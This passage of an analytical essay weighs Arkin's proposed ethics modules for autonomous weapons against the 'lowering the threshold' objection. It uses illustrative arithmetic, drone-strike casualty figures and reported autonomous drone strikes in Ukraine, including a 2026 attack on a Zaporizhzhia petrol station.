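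Arkin's standard for military robots is that they do better than human soldiers. Sparrow objects that this standard rests on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view, one that judges a weapon by its results. On that view, however, all the results count, including deaths in any additional attacks that armies carry out because the weapon seems safer. Critics call such an increase in attacks lowering the threshold for force. Arkin lists this among the objections to his proposal and refers readers to his other writings for an answer.

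### Attacks multiplied by harm

The sum itself is simple:

total wrongful harm = number of attacks × wrongful harm per attack

Suppose that an army's drones wrongfully kill 10 people in every 100 attacks and that an ethics module halves this rate. All the numbers in the table are invented:

| Case | Attacks | Wrongful deaths per 100 attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 100 | 10 | 10 |
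| Module, same number of attacks | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Module, twice as many attacks | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| Module, three times as many attacks | 300 | 5 | 15 |
| Module, three times as many, with the extra 200 in towns | 300 | 5 in open country, 12 in towns | 29 |

In the fourth row, every attack is safer than before, but total deaths have risen from 10 to 15. The last row is worse because the commander trusts the module enough to send drones where he previously would not, and they make more mistakes there. A tester who measured only the attacks in open country would still report that the module had halved the harm.

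The break-even point depends on how much harm the module prevents. If it prevents a share c of the wrongful harm in each attack, total harm falls only if

attacks with the module / attacks without it < 1 / (1 − c)

An ethics module that halves the harm from each attack reduces total harm as long as it leads to fewer than twice as many attacks. If it prevents 90% of the harm from each attack, total harm would still fall with almost ten times as many.

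Whether this arithmetic shows that ethics modules are harmful depends on why the number of attacks went up. Autonomous drones are cheap and hard to jam, so an army might have made 300 attacks with or without a module. In that case the module reduced the total from 30 to 15. The objection works only if the module caused extra attacks, for instance because lawyers would not have approved the drone without it.

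The number of wrongful deaths also depends on what the drones replace. If the extra 200 drone attacks took the place of 200 artillery strikes that would have wrongfully killed 40 people, total wrongful deaths would fall from 50 to 15, even though those from drone attacks would rise from 10 to 15.

Lawful attacks kill civilians too, and even a module that worked perfectly would permit those attacks. Suppose that every 100 attacks also cause 20 civilian deaths that the rule of proportionality allows. Then 100 attacks without the module kill 30 civilians, while 300 attacks with it kill 75. A government that reported only the wrongful deaths would leave out 40 of the 45 additional deaths. However, the extra attacks might shorten a war, and nobody can reliably estimate how many lives that would save.

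In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of autonomous weapons without adding up harms, because they think just war theory does not work that way. They mainly ask whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, a test that a weapon could pass or fail. For example, a town might have been safe because the army would not risk its infantry there, until the army began attacking it with drones to reduce the danger to soldiers elsewhere. Total deaths might fall, but the people in the town could fairly ask why they had to bear the risk.

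### What armed drones show about both factors

To apply the calculation to a real weapon, researchers would need to know how often the weapon attacks, whom it kills, and how many attacks the armed force would have made without it. The closest real-world comparison is with remotely piloted drones, which were also promoted as precise but are controlled by people.

The number of civilians killed per strike is hard to establish. In 2016 the American government reported that 473 strikes outside its war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organisation that tracked the strikes, estimated between 380 and 801 civilian deaths for the same period. Using the government's count of strikes, the official figures give about 0.14 to 0.25 deaths per strike and the Bureau's give 0.8 to 1.7. The Bureau's lowest estimate is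 more than three times the government's highest. With estimates this far apart, it could be impossible to tell whether an ethics module had halved the true figure.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States who had access to classified data, made a more direct comparison. He found that drone strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This counts against Arkin's claim about self-preservation. The drone crews were in no danger and could watch a target for hours, and they still did worse than pilots who might be shot down. The finding covers only one year, though, and outsiders can't check whether the drones had the harder missions.

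The evidence on the number of attacks is suggestive but not conclusive. By independent counts, the United States carried out roughly ten drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007 and more than a hundred in 2010. Better drones made the increase possible, but the US government had also changed its policy, and the war in neighboring Afghanistan had grown. No one knows how many of those attacks would have happened without drones, as raids or bombing by crewed aircraft.

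Two statements by the American government support the threshold argument more directly. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it didn't need approval to continue its operations in Libya, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and its forces faced little risk of casualties. Low risk to a country's own forces can therefore remove a political obstacle to military action. In 2013 President Obama warned that the precision of drone strikes and the secrecy around them could lead a president to see them as a cure-all for terrorism.

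Drones already remove one obstacle to deployment, the risk to pilots. An ethics module would address another by reducing the civilian deaths that leaders expect. This would matter to leaders who fear courts, allies or voters, but might matter little to others. The experience with drones therefore makes the threshold argument credible but does not show how large a module's effect would be.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

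On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and investigators told Kramer, reporting for the *New York Times*, that no pilot had guided it. People had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was near, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

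According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent out no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside. The data were not encrypted, so investigators could see pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

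Some of these findings are stronger than others. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas don't prove that a drone chose its own target, since it could have been following a programmed route. The minicomputer doesn't prove it either, because the same hardware can be used for navigation. The main evidence is the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, which Rzeczpospolita reports with the condition that the findings hold up. The account is plausible and detailed, but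 the code still needs independent confirmation.

Even if everything in the account is true, people made the worst decision. They chose a petrol station in a city, and local air defence officials describe the pumps and tanks Russia has targeted in these tests as civilian objects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the three people killed, but the operators also chose the place, which makes their responsibility easier to establish than if they had sent the drone to look for fuel tanks anywhere in the region.

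An ethics module would probably have made little difference. Arkin's governor could have blocked the attack with a rule that protects civilian fuel stations, but the people who loaded the target would also have had to load that rule. MinAI, Galliott and Scholz's software for recognising protected symbols and people, would have found no protected symbol, such as a red cross, on the propane tank. The drone also apparently flew into the wall next to the tank, and a program that checks whether the tank is a lawful target can't prevent that. A rule that called off attacks wherever people were close by might have turned the drone away earlier.

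The three people killed in the strike were less than 1% of the civilians killed in Ukraine that month. The United Nations counted at least 437, according to PBS's *Russian drones kill a woman and 9-year-old son at home* (2026).

### The limits in weapons now in use

The other reported case is the unconfirmed Ukrainian test of "Terminator mode" in about 2024. The drones' manufacturer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described only one limit on them, the area in which they operated. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said the test never led to wider use.

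The table sets these drones beside two other weapons. The American Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with piloted fighters:

| Weapon | Limits that people reportedly set in advance | Reported check against the law of war |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area, flight time, radar signals as targets | None described |
| Ukrainian drones in the 2024 test | Search area | None described |
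| Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | A particular petrol station and certain types of object | None described |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | "Legal and operational constraints" | Possibly, but without details |

The entries for the Ukrainian and Russian drones follow what Kokhanovskyi and the Ukrainian investigators described, and a manufacturer or an army could have left something out. But Kokhanovskyi's description makes an ethics module unlikely, because software that spared the wounded would not kill everything it saw. The object types in the Russian drone's code served as a list of what to attack, whereas a no-strike filter lists what the weapon must spare.

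The American programme is the most likely to put something like an ethics module in a major weapon. Small Wars Journal describes its approach as "compliance by design", with constraints built in from the start and the decision to use force left to a person. That could mean software that blocks attacks on listed hospitals, or only a mechanism that prevents the weapon from firing until a person gives the command. Outsiders cannot tell whether the design contains a check like Arkin's until the Air Force publishes it, and a commentator's description is weak evidence that it does.

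Limits on place and time have an advantage over ethics modules because they work without having to recognise people. A drone that can't leave a stretch of the front can't attack a town 30 kilometres away, however bad its software is. But once the drone is inside the permitted area, the limit doesn't protect a medic or a soldier with his hands up.

### Jamming, pilots and cost

Military needs explain the reported deployments better than ethics modules do. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its pilot. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukraine's defence intelligence agency believes that another Russian drone, the V2U, compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain because Ukrainian jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Pilots are valuable targets, as Kramer reports, so an army loses fewer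 of them if it needs fewer near the front. The computer that makes this possible costs a few hundred dollars.

Sparrow described the pressures toward autonomous weapons in 2016. Satellite links can carry the data for only a limited number of drones, and an enemy would probably attack the satellites early in a major war. A submarine that keeps in radio contact risks giving away its position. Air combat may become too fast for human reactions. Human operators also need salaries, training and medical care. None of these reasons depends on whether the weapon behaves better than a soldier. Arkin sees the same trend and writes that military efficiency and economics make autonomous weapons inevitable unless the law stops them. He offers his software as a way to improve weapons that armies will want with or without it.

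The American armed forces showed little urgency about that offer. When Communications of the ACM asked Arkin whether the Defense Department intended to use his design, he answered, "You have to ask them." He said researchers finish a project, hand it in and get little or no feedback. His grant was also far smaller than his earlier ones from the department, which he thought might reflect its limited enthusiasm for the subject. The department had not lost interest altogether, since it kept talking to him.

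Ukraine's case suggests that rules for people can restrain an army more than software in the weapon. HuffPost Greece reports that the government prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, which would explain why the 2024 test remained a single experiment. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian regiment of unmanned systems, said that his forces don't use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. This restraint may not last, since Kokhanovskyi said that the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rules. Meduza reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Either the ban has exceptions or Ukraine has already begun to loosen it. No one in these accounts mentions an ethics module as a reason to keep the restrictions or to relax them.

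The promise of better conduct may have influenced diplomacy more. The United States cited humanitarian benefits in Geneva and was among the countries that opposed binding rules in November 2026. But it also had the usual military reasons to oppose them, and it might well have taken the same position if Arkin had never built his governor.

The threshold argument against ethics modules is much weaker where an army would use autonomous weapons anyway. Russia apparently sent its drones to Zaporizhzhia without an ethics module, so it would not have needed one to justify those attacks, and any unlawful attack a module blocked would have been a gain. But a force that aims at petrol stations has little reason to install one. The argument applies more strongly to armed forces whose lawyers or voters would otherwise prevent the weapon's use, because a trusted module could change the decision. To document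 such a case, researchers would need records showing that officials rejected a weapon without the module, approved it once engineers had added one, and then ordered attacks that they would not have made with other means.
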